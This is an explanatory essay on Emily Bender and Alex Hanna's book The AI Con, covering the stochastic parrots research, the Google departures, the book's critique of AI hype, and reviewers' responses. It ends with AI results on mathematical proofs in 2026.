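# The AI Con: Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's argument that "AI" is a marketing con

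## The authors, the book and the earlier "stochastic parrots" research

*The AI Con* is a 2025 book by Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Bender and Hanna claim that "AI" is a marketing term that companies apply to several unrelated kinds of automation when they profit from buyers thinking of a product as humanlike. They argue that chatbots produce text without thought or intention. They also argue that people who promise great things from AI and people who warn that it could wipe out humanity both help to sell it, while harms such as wrongful arrests get too little attention. Harper published the book in the United States on 13 May, and the Bodley Head published it in Britain on 22 May.

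Much of the book's argument depends on a view of language software that Bender had set out by 2021. That view is hard to follow without knowing what the software does.

### How a language model produces text

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given some words, it computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that could follow. In this simplified example, which uses invented probabilities, the model has only four candidates for the next word in "The cat climbed up the".

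| Next word | Probability | Range of the random number |
|---|---|---|
| tree | 0.60 | 0.00 to 0.60 |
| stairs | 0.20 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| curtain | 0.15 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| ladder | 0.05 | 0.95 to 1.00 |

The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.71, the next word is "stairs". The program adds that word to the sentence and repeats the process for each new word until the text is finished. A draw of 0.30 would have given "tree". This randomness is one reason the same question can get different answers. "Stochastic" means involving chance.

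The probabilities come from training. The model predicts the next word in stretches of real text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the word that actually came next would score a little higher. Companies that build chatbots add further rounds of training, using people's ratings of answers or automatic checks on them, but the model still produces text by drawing one word at a time.

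### The octopus

Bender came to this technology from the study of grammar. She completed her doctorate in linguistics at Stanford in 2000, worked on grammar engineering at a start-up, and has taught since 2003 at the University of Washington, where she launched a master's programme in computational linguistics. *You Are Not a Parrot*, a magazine profile (Weil, 2023), describes Bender's surprise at how little linguistics she found at conferences on language software. She began asking speakers which language they were working on, even when everyone knew it was English.

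Bender then asked, with Alexander Koller of Saarland University, whether a program could learn meaning from word prediction alone. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), where NLU stands for natural language understanding, defines form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes, or movements of the mouth or hands. It defines meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language. They write this relation as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intention that a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. Training on plain text gives a model a huge number of expressions but none of the intentions.

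In their thought experiment, an octopus takes the model's place. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and type messages to each other over an undersea telegraph cable. The octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see either island, but is extremely good at spotting statistical patterns. After listening long enough, O can predict how B will reply to A. It also notices that certain words appear in similar contexts and are often interchangeable. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

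Small talk goes well, since a reply only has to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends building instructions and asks for suggestions. O has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it repeats what B used to say in reply to similar-looking messages, "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied with this, but only A has made sense of the reply. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for a way to make a weapon. O fails because a useful answer requires connecting the words to actual bears and sticks and reasoning about them, and nothing sent over the cable contained that connection. Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and got back "You're not going to get away with this!"

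The GPT-2 reply is funny, but it is the weakest evidence in the paper because the argument is supposed to hold for models of any size. Bender and Koller respond to the objection that more text might be enough by arguing that people constantly have new things to say, so the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that the octopus can only memorise. If it generalised well from patterns, it might give useful advice about bears while still not knowing "meaning" as Bender and Koller define it.

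Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems trained only on form. If the training data pair text with photographs, or label how one sentence relates to another, a model could pick up some meaning from them. Colleagues pointed out that a collection of computer programs contains tests listing inputs and expected outputs, from which a model might learn what code does. Bender and Koller accepted this, provided that the developer equips the model to recognise such tests. They even wrote that language models "may well end up being important components" of a full solution. They also advised distrusting high test scores. BERT, a Google language model, did surprisingly well on one test of understanding arguments by relying on telltale words. When researchers added examples that negated one part of the original, its score fell to chance.

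Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, rejects the definition. He told Weil that he prefers a broader one, in which a word's meaning is a description of the contexts where it appears. A model that has learned those contexts has then learned meaning, more or less by definition. No experiment will settle which definition is right, but an experiment can test whether a model can help with the bear.

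### The 2021 paper

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues moved the argument from theory to consequences. Timnit Gebru, who shared first authorship with Bender, had co-led Google's Ethical AI team. The paper reviews existing research and reports no new experiments. It appeared after the largest language models had grown from 340 million parameters to 1.6 trillion in about two years.

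The phrase "stochastic parrot", which Bender coined, appears more than halfway through the paper. A language model, they write, is "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely they are to combine but "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". The reasoning behind this description comes from the octopus paper. Most of the rest of the stochastic parrots paper is about what happens when organisations build and use such systems at scale.

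Bender and her colleagues begin with the carbon emissions and expense of training large language models. They cite researchers who estimated that training one translation model, including an automated search for the best network design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. The same researchers estimated that raising a standard translation score by 0.1 points took $150,000 of computing. Such sums shut out poorer laboratories. Bender and her colleagues also ask whether the emissions are fair to the people most likely to suffer from climate change, such as those in the Maldives, when nobody was building large models for their languages.

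"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that even a large amount of internet text comes from a narrow sample of people. GPT-2's developers gathered pages linked from Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Women and girls made up at most 15 percent of Wikipedia's editors in the surveys the paper cites. Filtering can narrow the sample further. The makers of one large collection removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex, and so probably lost many pages written by and for gay and transgender people. A model trained on the resulting text also retains the attitudes of the time when the text was collected, even as social views change. The paper recommends collecting only as much text as the builders can afford to document.

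Models reproduce the biases in this material. Researchers had found that BERT linked phrases about disabled people with more negative words, and that GPT-3 could produce abusive sentences from harmless prompts. According to the paper, auditing has limits because an auditor has to know in advance which groups and slights to look for.

The last concern, misleading fluency, is closest to the later book. People who read a sentence in their own language automatically imagine someone who meant it, even if no one did. They therefore trust fluent output that nobody vouches for. Extremists could use such output to fill a message board with fake sympathisers. A translation could also read smoothly but be wrong, as when Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him.

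### The departures from Google

Gebru lost her job at Google over the paper before it was published. She and the company agree on much of what happened. According to *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021), Google executive Megan Kacholia told Gebru in November 2020 to retract the paper or remove the names of Google staff from it. Gebru's manager could read her a document of objections but not give it to her. Gebru replied with six pages of questions, then offered to remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the work and how, and set up a more open process for future papers. Otherwise, she would leave after making arrangements for her team. The same day, she wrote to an internal mailing list for women, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and urging colleagues to stop writing diversity documents.

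Kacholia refused the conditions and ended Gebru's employment immediately, citing the email to the list. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned.

In *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, Platformer printed Gebru's message to the list and the company's case, as Jeff Dean, then head of research, presented it to staff. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, though Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for reviewers. He also criticized the paper for leaving out newer work on making models more efficient and reducing bias. Gebru wrote that more than 30 researchers had been sent a draft, and that the public relations and policy staff had been given advance notice but did nothing for two months except ask for updates.

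Reviewers often make complaints like Dean's about scholarship, and authors usually get the chance to answer them. Gebru had asked for that chance. Whether or not she resigned, Google decided the timing. She had named conditions for leaving at a later date, and Kacholia wrote that her departure "should happen faster than your email reflects".

Google then suspended Margaret Mitchell, who led the team with Gebru, in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. Sources inside Google told Simonite that she had written a script to retrieve notes from her work email about incidents she thought discriminatory. The company told the news site Axios, in *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), that she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by removing confidential documents and other employees' private data. Weil reports that both women believed Google was retaliating against them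 and that both took their stories to the press. Mitchell appears on the published paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a name she chose to mark that some authors were missing from it. Bender (2021) credited six collaborators in her slides for a talk on *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, but the published paper names only three authors besides her.

### Hanna and the benchmark paper

Hanna was a senior research scientist on the same team. She had studied computer science, mathematics and sociology, earned a doctorate in sociology from the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2016 and taught at the University of Toronto. She later left Google for DAIR, the institute Gebru founded after her own departure.

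She and Bender had met online in 2020, and they soon worked together on a paper about benchmarks, the shared sets of test questions researchers use to compare systems. The computer scientist Inioluwa Deborah Raji led the work. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a *Sesame Street* picture book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. He finds a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall, a room of things that can tickle you and a last door, marked "Everything Else", that leads outside.

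They compared two benchmarks to this museum. ImageNet is a vast collection of labelled photographs that one of its creators called an attempt to map the whole world of objects. In its 2011 version, 45 percent of the images came from the United States and about 1 percent from China. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) began with an informal survey of colleagues that produced 30 proposed tasks. Its makers cut the list to eight or nine, partly for reasons such as licensing. The remaining tasks are all in English and involve labelling single sentences or pairs of sentences.

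Raji and colleagues fault the benchmarks on construct validity, meaning how well a test measures what people say it measures. No theory of vision or language guided the choice of tasks, so a high score shows skill at those tasks but doesn't establish general ability. Companies made claims about general ability anyway. In January 2021 Microsoft called a model's above-human result on GLUE's successor a milestone "toward general AI". Raji and colleagues accept benchmarks for narrow, practical jobs, but for anything broader they recommend audits, error analysis and tests designed to make a system fail. Their argument also implies that a poor score on a benchmark cannot rule out general ability, which sceptics can overlook.

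### From podcast to book

The podcast began with a group chat in April 2022, when Bender, Hanna, Gebru and Mitchell were looking for an easier way to answer inflated claims that were too long to address in a Twitter reply. Mitchell suggested copying *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television show whose characters talk over bad science-fiction films. A few months later Bender came across "Can Machines Learn How to Behave?", an hour-long blog post by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, and Hanna joined her to critique it live on the streaming site Twitch. They had planned on one hour but needed three sessions, which grew into the series *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. In August 2023 the pair published an essay in *Scientific American* urging readers to focus on the harm AI was already doing rather than on talk of human extinction. By late 2024 they were writing the book.

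The earlier papers were hardly concerned with the term "AI". Bender and Koller refer to humanlike language understanding, without irony, as "a grand challenge of artificial intelligence", and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" mentions AI only in passing. It is about language models, and it advises the researchers who build them to plan first, document the data and consider smaller systems. In The AI Con, Bender and Hanna write for the general public, officials and managers. They extend the criticism to software that screens job applicants, matches faces or recommends films, and they ask who makes money when all of it is called "AI".

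"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" used the Palestinian man's arrest in 2021 to show how a fluent translation can hide an error. The book's first chapter lists the arrest with a Tesla crash and a lawyer's use of invented precedents, as cases of people trusting a machine because somebody had oversold it.

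## What the book argues and how reviewers received it

Bender and Hanna argue that overselling begins with the name "AI". They note that calculators do arithmetic far better than any person, yet nobody sells them as "AI". A product therefore does not get the label just for being good at a mental task. Someone also has to liken it to a human being, usually by suggesting that it can do something that needs judgement, perception or creativity.

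### Five kinds of automation

Bender and Hanna prefer the word "automation" to "AI" because it makes people ask which task a machine has taken over. They sort the products that companies sell as AI into five groups.

| Kind of automation | Examples in the book |
|---|---|
| Decisions | Setting bail, approving loans, screening job applications, allocating benefits |
| Classification | Finding every photo of Grandma, matching a security-camera frame to driving-licence photos |
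| Recommendation | Ordering a social media feed, suggesting films on Netflix |
| Transcription and translation | Turning speech into text, reading number plates, translating between languages |
| Text and image generation | ChatGPT, Gemini, DALL-E |

Calling all of these "AI" makes each look cleverer than it would alone. If people believe that the same "intelligence" sharpens their holiday photos and answers their questions, both products seem more impressive, and people are more willing to let software decide who gets benefits. Chatbots contribute most to this effect because readers imagine a mind behind fluent text, as Bender's earlier papers had argued. A program that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending seems more capable because it shares a name with chatbots, even though it can't hold a conversation.

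Bender (2026) restates the claim with a longer list in *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article dated January. The list includes programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, match faces, or supposedly detect criminals from photographs. She writes that these are separate systems, each built for its own purpose, even though some share components. She accepts that "artificial intelligence" names a research field, which has held its own conferences since 1969, but declines to define the term further.

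However, a vague word can still name something real. "Vehicle" is a useful word even though it covers both canoes and lorries, which have no mechanism in common. Bender and Hanna could answer that "vehicle", unlike "AI", doesn't lead people to trust one product because of what another can do. But many of the products on their list also share a method, since they extract patterns from training data. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose tests for AI Bender discusses, ask among other things whether a programmer wrote the system's behaviour directly or whether it emerged from examples or a search. By that test a calculator isn't AI, however it is marketed, because someone wrote its rules.

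The claim about separate systems has also become dated. One chatbot can now translate a letter, transcribe a recording, sort pictures and write a summary, which covers several rows of the table. But a buyer who keeps the five kinds apart is less likely to mistake a chatbot's skill at summaries for evidence that a bail score is fair.

### How hype works

Bender and Hanna describe hype as the message that people must buy or invest in something early or miss out. Managers hear that competitors will overtake them, teachers that they are failing to prepare their pupils for work, and students that their classmates will get the jobs. In *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, a 2025 KQED podcast episode, Bender said she responds to questions about students being left behind by asking, "where is everybody going?"

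She also described "citations to the future", in which a seller admits a product has faults but promises a later version will fix them. Nobody excuses a car that does 35 miles to the gallon because a later model will do 50. The comparison is fair for someone choosing software to use today, but less helpful to a government planning for the next five years, which has to guess what later models will do.

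All technology hype is meant to sell things. Bender and Hanna think AI hype also has a cultural function, because it connects the product to a popular fantasy about machines with minds. Before OpenAI demonstrated a voice assistant, its chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted the word "her". *Her* is a film about a caring, competent operating system voiced by Scarlett Johansson. The assistant sounded a lot like Johansson, who had not agreed to it. Bender and Hanna count films about murderous robots as part of the same fantasy.

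The design magazine Eye noted that the book uses "hype" more often than "con". Unlike hype, a con requires the seller to know that the goods are bad. Bender and Hanna allow that some sellers seem to believe their own marketing, but write that "what really matters is that they can sell it that way". Their argument about hype can succeed without proof that anyone lied, even though the title suggests deception.

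### From Dartmouth to ELIZA

The name "artificial intelligence" dates from a 1955 proposal in which the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues sought money for a two-month workshop at Dartmouth College the following summer. Bender writes that they needed a name to cover a mix of topics, including programming languages, artificial neurons and machines that improve themselves. According to the book, McCarthy also wanted a name that would exclude Norbert Wiener, the pioneer of the neighbouring field of cybernetics, because of personal differences. The proposal relied on a "conjecture" that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Bender complains that calling the idea a conjecture spared McCarthy and his colleagues from having to support it, though the word also made clear that it was a guess.

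Bender and Hanna say that the field's founders then won military funding by stressing the contest with the Soviet Union and arguing that people weren't so complicated. Marvin Minsky, who organised the workshop with McCarthy, wrote in 1956 that human beings were very complicated machines, which would mean that electronic circuits might replace some of them.

Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) came to the opposite view after writing ELIZA, a chatbot he described in print in 1966. ELIZA followed simple rules for swapping pronouns and adding stock phrases, so that "You hate me" produced "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum had it imitate a psychotherapist who mostly repeats patients' statements as questions, because such a therapist needs almost no knowledge of the world. He expected anyone who saw the rules to stop imagining that the program understood.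 Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it, and psychologists talked excitedly about offering it to patients. Weizenbaum spent the rest of his life criticising AI.

Funding fell after official reports in the United States in 1966 and Britain in 1973 described great enthusiasm and disappointing results. In a later slump, companies selling machine translation, speech synthesis and robotics avoided calling their products AI. The label came back in the 2010s, after cheaper chips and plentiful online data made a technique called deep learning practical. In 2012 Google paid $44 million for a company with a paper but no product, founded by the researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students. In the second quarter of 2024, venture capitalists put $27.1 billion, nearly half of their total investments, into AI and machine learning.

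These label changes are better evidence for the marketing claim than the Dartmouth story. Companies dropped the name "AI" when it put investors off and took it up again when it attracted them, whereas the Dartmouth name came from a funding proposal, which needed a title anyway.

### Oversold, trusted and harmful

In most of the harmful cases in the book's first chapter, as in the Palestinian man's arrest, someone oversells a system, people trust it, and they or others get hurt.

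- In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters. Software had searched 49 million photos and matched his driving-licence picture to a video of a theft that someone else had committed. The detectives acknowledged the mistake only when Williams held the printed frame next to his face. Williams is Black, as are most of the people involved in known false matches.
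- In August 2020, during the pandemic, British students who could not sit their A-level exams received grades from an algorithm that took account of earlier results at their schools. Hundreds protested outside Downing Street, and officials switched to teachers' assessments.
- In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model that it promoted as able to summarise papers and solve maths problems. Scientists swapped examples of its fake citations, and the demonstration lasted three days.
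- In 2023 the lawyer Steven Schwartz, whose client was suing an airline, filed a brief with precedents from ChatGPT. The airline's lawyers couldn't find some of the cases. The judge asked for the full opinions, Schwartz produced only excerpts, and the court fined him and his co-counsel.

Schwartz's case fits the pattern well. Galactica was oversold, but the story has no obvious victim. The exam algorithm caused harm, but the results would have been just as unfair if a clerk had applied the same formula by hand, so its likeness to a human mind hardly mattered. Bender and Hanna admit that some stories don't fit, and say that in most of those the harm is diffuse or undocumented. This explanation makes the pattern hard to disprove. A list of failures, however carefully sourced, also can't show how often a system fails.

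Lawson's *Book Review* (2025), written for the legal-research site LLRX, blames many such failures on untrained users, as people blame bad drivers for car accidents. But users learn what a product can do partly from the people who sell it. In May 2023, a Texas professor, Jared Mumm, pasted his students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. It answered yes, and he gave the whole class incomplete grades. His mistake was easy to make because ChatGPT's makers present it as something that answers questions.

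Automation can also hide who is responsible for a decision. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot called Diella would become a cabinet minister and decide public tenders, to prevent corruption. According to Bender, a computer can make these decisions if they are mechanical, but she thinks it far more likely that they need judgement, in which case elected officials are avoiding their job.

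### Jobs, hidden workers and electricity

Hanna told the technology news site GeekWire that AI isn't going to take your job but "will likely make your job shittier". An employer lays people off because software can supposedly do their work, then hires them or others as gig workers to fix its output. Bender and Hanna's *Beyond the Hype* explains why this worried Hollywood screenwriters. A studio could have a chatbot draft a script, then pay a writer the rewrite rate, which is much lower than the fee for an original script. Translators already get offers to correct machine translations for less money, though the work is not correspondingly easier.

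The Philosophical Salon, an online magazine, finds the book contradictory because it treats chatbots as useless when it judges their output and as effective when it counts the jobs they damage. Both claims can be true if the employer saves money and someone else has to put up with the result. But making both claims commits Bender and Hanna to the view that the output is worth something to someone, even if only as a cheap first draft.

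Bender and Hanna raise the same concern about public services. They expect politicians to use chatbots as an excuse for cutting budgets, while people with power continue to see human doctors, teachers and lawyers. Greg Corrado, Google's head of health AI, praised the company's medical model but said he wouldn't want it in his own family's care.

Bender and Hanna write in the book that "AI is always people", and Bender gives examples. One research firm estimated that about 80 percent of the effort in building a machine-learning product goes into preparing data. Badly paid people in poorer countries do much of this work. They label images, rate chatbots' answers and view horrible material so that users don't have to. Workers in Mexico have steered supposedly driverless American cars when needed, and workers in India ran Amazon's checkout-free shops. The brokers do better than the workers, and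 one of them, Mercor, which supplies AI companies with doctors, lawyers and other specialists as gig workers, was valued at $10 billion in late 2025.

These examples support different conclusions. If a person in another country is secretly driving the car, the company has misled its customers about the automation. But a chatbot whose answers were rated by people during training still writes its replies without them once it is finished. The raters' low pay is a serious complaint, but it doesn't make the automation fake.

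Bender and Hanna also blame AI for carbon emissions, pollution from chipmaking and fumes from data centres' backup generators. In *AI as the Logic of Capitalist Domination*, Afary (2026) reviews the book alongside Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* and cites an estimate from Crawford that a single data centre uses 1.7 million gallons of water a day. Bender cites a 2025 International Energy Agency report that put the electricity supplied to the world's data centres at 460 terawatt-hours in 2024. AI accounts for only part of that, but she argues that demand for large models is driving the construction of much bigger data centres.

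KQED's host cited an estimate by *MIT Technology Review* that a five-second AI video takes about 3.4 million joules, or just under one kilowatt-hour, enough to run a microwave oven for over an hour. At that rate, a million such videos a day would use about 0.34 terawatt-hours a year, less than a tenth of one percent of the data-centre total. A typed answer takes far less energy than a video, so one person saves very little by avoiding chatbots. How many data centres companies build and what powers them matters more for the environment, and communities and governments can influence this more than individual users can.

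### The remedies

Bender and Hanna approve of some automation, such as spell-checkers and software that helps radiologists decide which parts of a scan need the closest attention. To tell good uses from bad, Bender asks what goes into the system, what comes out, and whether the output could sensibly come from that input. A recording of speech contains enough information for a transcript, but a photograph of a face can't reveal whether someone is a criminal, because "criminal" is a social category. She explains these questions most fully in *Taking on the AI Con*, an interview with Hendrix (2025).

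If the system passes, there are more questions to ask. Who did the work of building it? Does the training data resemble the situations in which people will use the system? Did anyone test it on the job in question? Who benefits, who could be harmed, and what can they do about it? Bender treats a missing answer as a strong reason to say no. None of these questions requires technical knowledge, so a town council could ask a salesman all of them in an afternoon.

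Chatbots like ChatGPT fail Bender's own test. She told KQED that she sees no reasonable uses for them, because they harm workers and the environment and cut people off from sources. Someone who types a medical question into a search engine might find pages from a hospital, a celebrity doctor and a forum of fellow patients, and can judge each by its source, whereas a chatbot blends them into one answer. This is a good reason to want links, but it applies less to someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph. The test's questions are meant to be answered case by case, and another person could answer them honestly and approve some of the uses that Bender rejects.

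For workers, the main remedy is a union contract. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Hanna told GeekWire that many organisations now have contracts that require employers to inform workers about synthetic media and let workers refuse to use it. Journalists at Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable, have won limits too. But American unions have few members, and Hanna conceded to Hendrix that organising data workers across countries is very hard.

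Bender and Hanna also want laws that make companies disclose how they use automation and let people quickly correct an automated decision. Stronger data rights, like those in European privacy law, would limit what companies can collect. Some gig workers in California have used the state's privacy law to demand their data. Artists can treat their pictures with Glaze and Nightshade, tools that interfere with the training of image generators.

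Anyone can use the last two remedies. "Ridicule as praxis" means laughing at inflated claims, which Bender says helps people get used to the idea that they can reject them. "Strategic refusal" means declining to use AI products or to supply data for them. Afary notes that the book gives librarians a special role in this, teaching people to find sources and judge them in context.

### Reception

Many reviewers liked *The AI Con*. The book's website quotes *The Guardian* calling Bender and Hanna "refreshingly sarcastic" and their case persuasive. The *Los Angeles Review of Books* attributed much of the book's force to its sharp, comic tone. The website selects favorable quotes, but *Library Journal*'s full review is just as warm, crediting Bender and Hanna with "a thorough, witty, and accessible argument against AI".

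Lawson found the same tone grating. He wrote that the book "often privileges snark over substance" and lumps older software, such as credit scoring, together with generative AI. He also objected that Bender and Hanna, who boast of checking footnotes, had quoted Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about teaching with AI, without naming him. He praised the book's points about energy use and underfunded social services.

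Some critics on the left think refusal is too weak as a political strategy. The Philosophical Salon asks "refusal in favour of what?" and argues that saying no without an alternative leaves the technology to those who already control it. *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* calls the focus on hype "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what is going on. Kevin Crane, who reviewed the book for the socialist site Counterfire, points out that most of its proposals are political demands about workplaces and laws, with only a brief appeal to readers not to use ChatGPT. The screenwriters' strike supports his reading, since the writers were refusing chatbot drafts in favour of being paid to write the scripts themselves.

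## Do the systems work?

The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog thinks chatbots are extremely useful and that Bender and Hanna have failed to notice. In *"The AI Con" Con*, he compares reading the book to travelling back to 2020, when its description of what AI can do would have been roughly accurate. Since then, he writes, models have invented mathematical proofs and taken over large parts of programming. He adds that Bender and Hanna admit they don't use the technology.

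The book covers events from 2022 or later, including Galactica, the invented precedents that the lawyer Steven Schwartz cited, and OpenAI's voice assistant. But its account of how chatbots work comes from Bender's papers of 2020 and 2021, and it calls ChatGPT "nothing more than souped-up autocomplete".

The economist Brad DeLong, who dislikes AI hype about as much as Bender and Hanna do, has a different complaint. In October 2025, before reading the book, he went to a panel on it at Berkeley where Hanna and Gebru spoke. He writes in *Notes on the Berkeley "The AI Con" Book Launch Event* (2025) that the speakers agreed on what AI is not, such as a digital god, but hardly tried to say what it is. Programs that predict the next word from the previous ones are old, and a simple one is called a Markov model. Some people might shrug that a chatbot is "just" a Markov model, while DeLong is amazed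 that anything like one can hold a conversation. He agrees that investors are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into a hype bubble, but he wants to know what they see in the software, because calling it hype doesn't explain why the hype has lasted.

### From word prediction to uselessness

Bender and Hanna argue that because a chatbot works by predicting the next word, it understands nothing, and so nobody should rely on it for work that needs understanding.

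Whether a program that predicts words can also understand them depends partly on the definition of understanding. If meaning is a link between words and something outside language, as Bender and Koller held, a program that has seen only words lacks it. Bentham's Bulldog objects that if a mechanical description of a chatbot shows that it doesn't understand, a mechanical description of the brain should show that people don't either. Human concepts also form through associations between groups of firing neurons, and neurons follow physical laws.

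He also objects that the book covers only the prediction stage of training. Most chatbots now go through a later stage called reinforcement learning. If a web page contains the problem 17 × 24, the algorithm in the prediction stage raises the probability of whatever came next on the page, right or wrong. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at the problem, a program checks each final answer against the correct one, 408, and the algorithm makes the successful attempts more probable.

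The finished model still draws one word at a time, but the probabilities now depend on what worked in training as well as on what people tend to write. Training a model on whether its programs pass tests comes close to the exception Bender and Koller made for code in their argument.

A language model produces text one word at a time, but it can select the last word of a line before writing the rest. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, they found activity they had linked to the words "rabbit" and "habit". Without intervention, the model ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" activity, it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

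The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also doesn't show that the system connects the word "rabbit" to actual rabbits, as Bender and Koller would ask. But its findings are hard to reconcile with the 2021 description of a system "haphazardly" stitching words together.

The step from "does not understand" to "is not useful" is weaker. A calculator understands nothing about money but is still useful for doing accounts, and Bender and Hanna approve of spell-checkers. Their argument also needs the claim that certain jobs can't be done well without understanding. That may be true of some jobs, but we can only find out which ones by testing the systems on them.

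### What the parrot metaphor still predicts

Bender has refused to debate comparisons that put people's humanity in question. According to Bentham's Bulldog, when the writer Robert Wright asked how she could know that AIs aren't conscious, given that nobody can be certain about other people either, she answered that she only talks with people who take her humanity for granted. She explains why in her slides for a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, which quote the question "how do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?" She follows it with definitions of dehumanisation, one of which covers any act implying that another person is less than fully human. OpenAI's Sam Altman had made the comparison in a 2022 tweet, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u".

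According to Bender's encyclopedia article, people have long described the brain in terms of the technology of their day. Descartes compared the nervous system to hydraulic machinery, Herbert Spencer compared it to a piano, and twentieth-century writers compared it to telephone wiring. The computer may be another such comparison, and its popularity doesn't prove that brains process information as computers do.

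However, the objection can start from the premise that Bender understands English, without questioning anyone's humanity. Her brain consists of cells that pass signals to one another, and a complete description of the cells need not mention understanding. So a mechanical description of something doesn't show that it lacks understanding. This leaves open whether any chatbot understands language. Bentham's Bulldog goes too far when he writes that neurons "work the same" as ChatGPT. As Bender points out, children, unlike chatbots, learn to talk among people who are attending to the same things as they are. Bentham's Bulldog also believes that people have immaterial souls, so he can hardly think the likeness is complete.

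In 2026 two creators of the "stochastic parrot" metaphor restated that it describes LLMs, not everything sold as AI. Margaret Mitchell did so in March, in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026), and Bender did so in May. Mitchell writes that people associate fluent language with intelligence and so conclude that LLMs are intelligent, which is "an error in logic that the framing was designed to name". In the February lecture, Bender had already distinguished LLMs from the models that predict protein shapes, which biologists find useful and which learn from carefully built datasets. She complained that calling both "AI" makes "synthetic text extruding machines" harder to criticise.

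Some sympathisers want to narrow the critique further. Eryk Salvaggio, who writes the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, said he was "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for agents, meaning systems in which models call tools and pass work to other models. He prefers the term "stochastic flocks".

Bender made a bolder prediction in an earlier version of the metaphor. She told an audience at Harvey Mudd College in November 2024 that when an LLM's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and that people might as well ask a Magic 8 ball, according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*. If she meant that LLMs are right about as often as a toy that gives random answers, the claim is false. She may have meant that nothing in how LLMs work is directed at truth, but results produced by chance can still be reliable, as with a die weighted to land on six 97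 times in 100.

The 2026 version of the argument is easier to defend. It predicts that readers will trust fluent text too much and that a wrong answer will sound as good as a right one. It doesn't predict how often answers will be wrong, so it can't support the claim that the products are useless. Bentham's Bulldog asks for "comparisons, not just a catalogue of grievances", and by late 2026 several comparisons were possible.

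### Mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to test whether AI output is correct or only sounds correct, because a fluent but faulty proof is worthless. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that an internal model had refuted a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the maximum was about n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The added part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs would rise only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements with more pairs than Erdős's formula allows.

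The economist Servaas Storm, citing Bender and Hanna, calls LLMs "powerful retrieval and plagiarism machines". Some of their successes fit this description. According to Scientific American, Google's Gemini "solved" Erdős problem 1089 by finding an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose author hadn't realised that it settled the question. But on problem 1196, Physics World reports, GPT-5.4 departed from the probability theory that mathematicians had used since Erdős and found a correct proof less than a page long. The Stanford mathematician Jared Lichtman called it a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the most elegant proofs.

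On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the main open problems in theoretical computer science. The conjecture limits how well any efficient program can approximate the best solution to many problems. One such problem is splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A known method guarantees at least 87.8 percent of the maximum. If the conjecture holds, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, meaning no efficient method can do it unless a whole class of famously hard problems turns out to be easy. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

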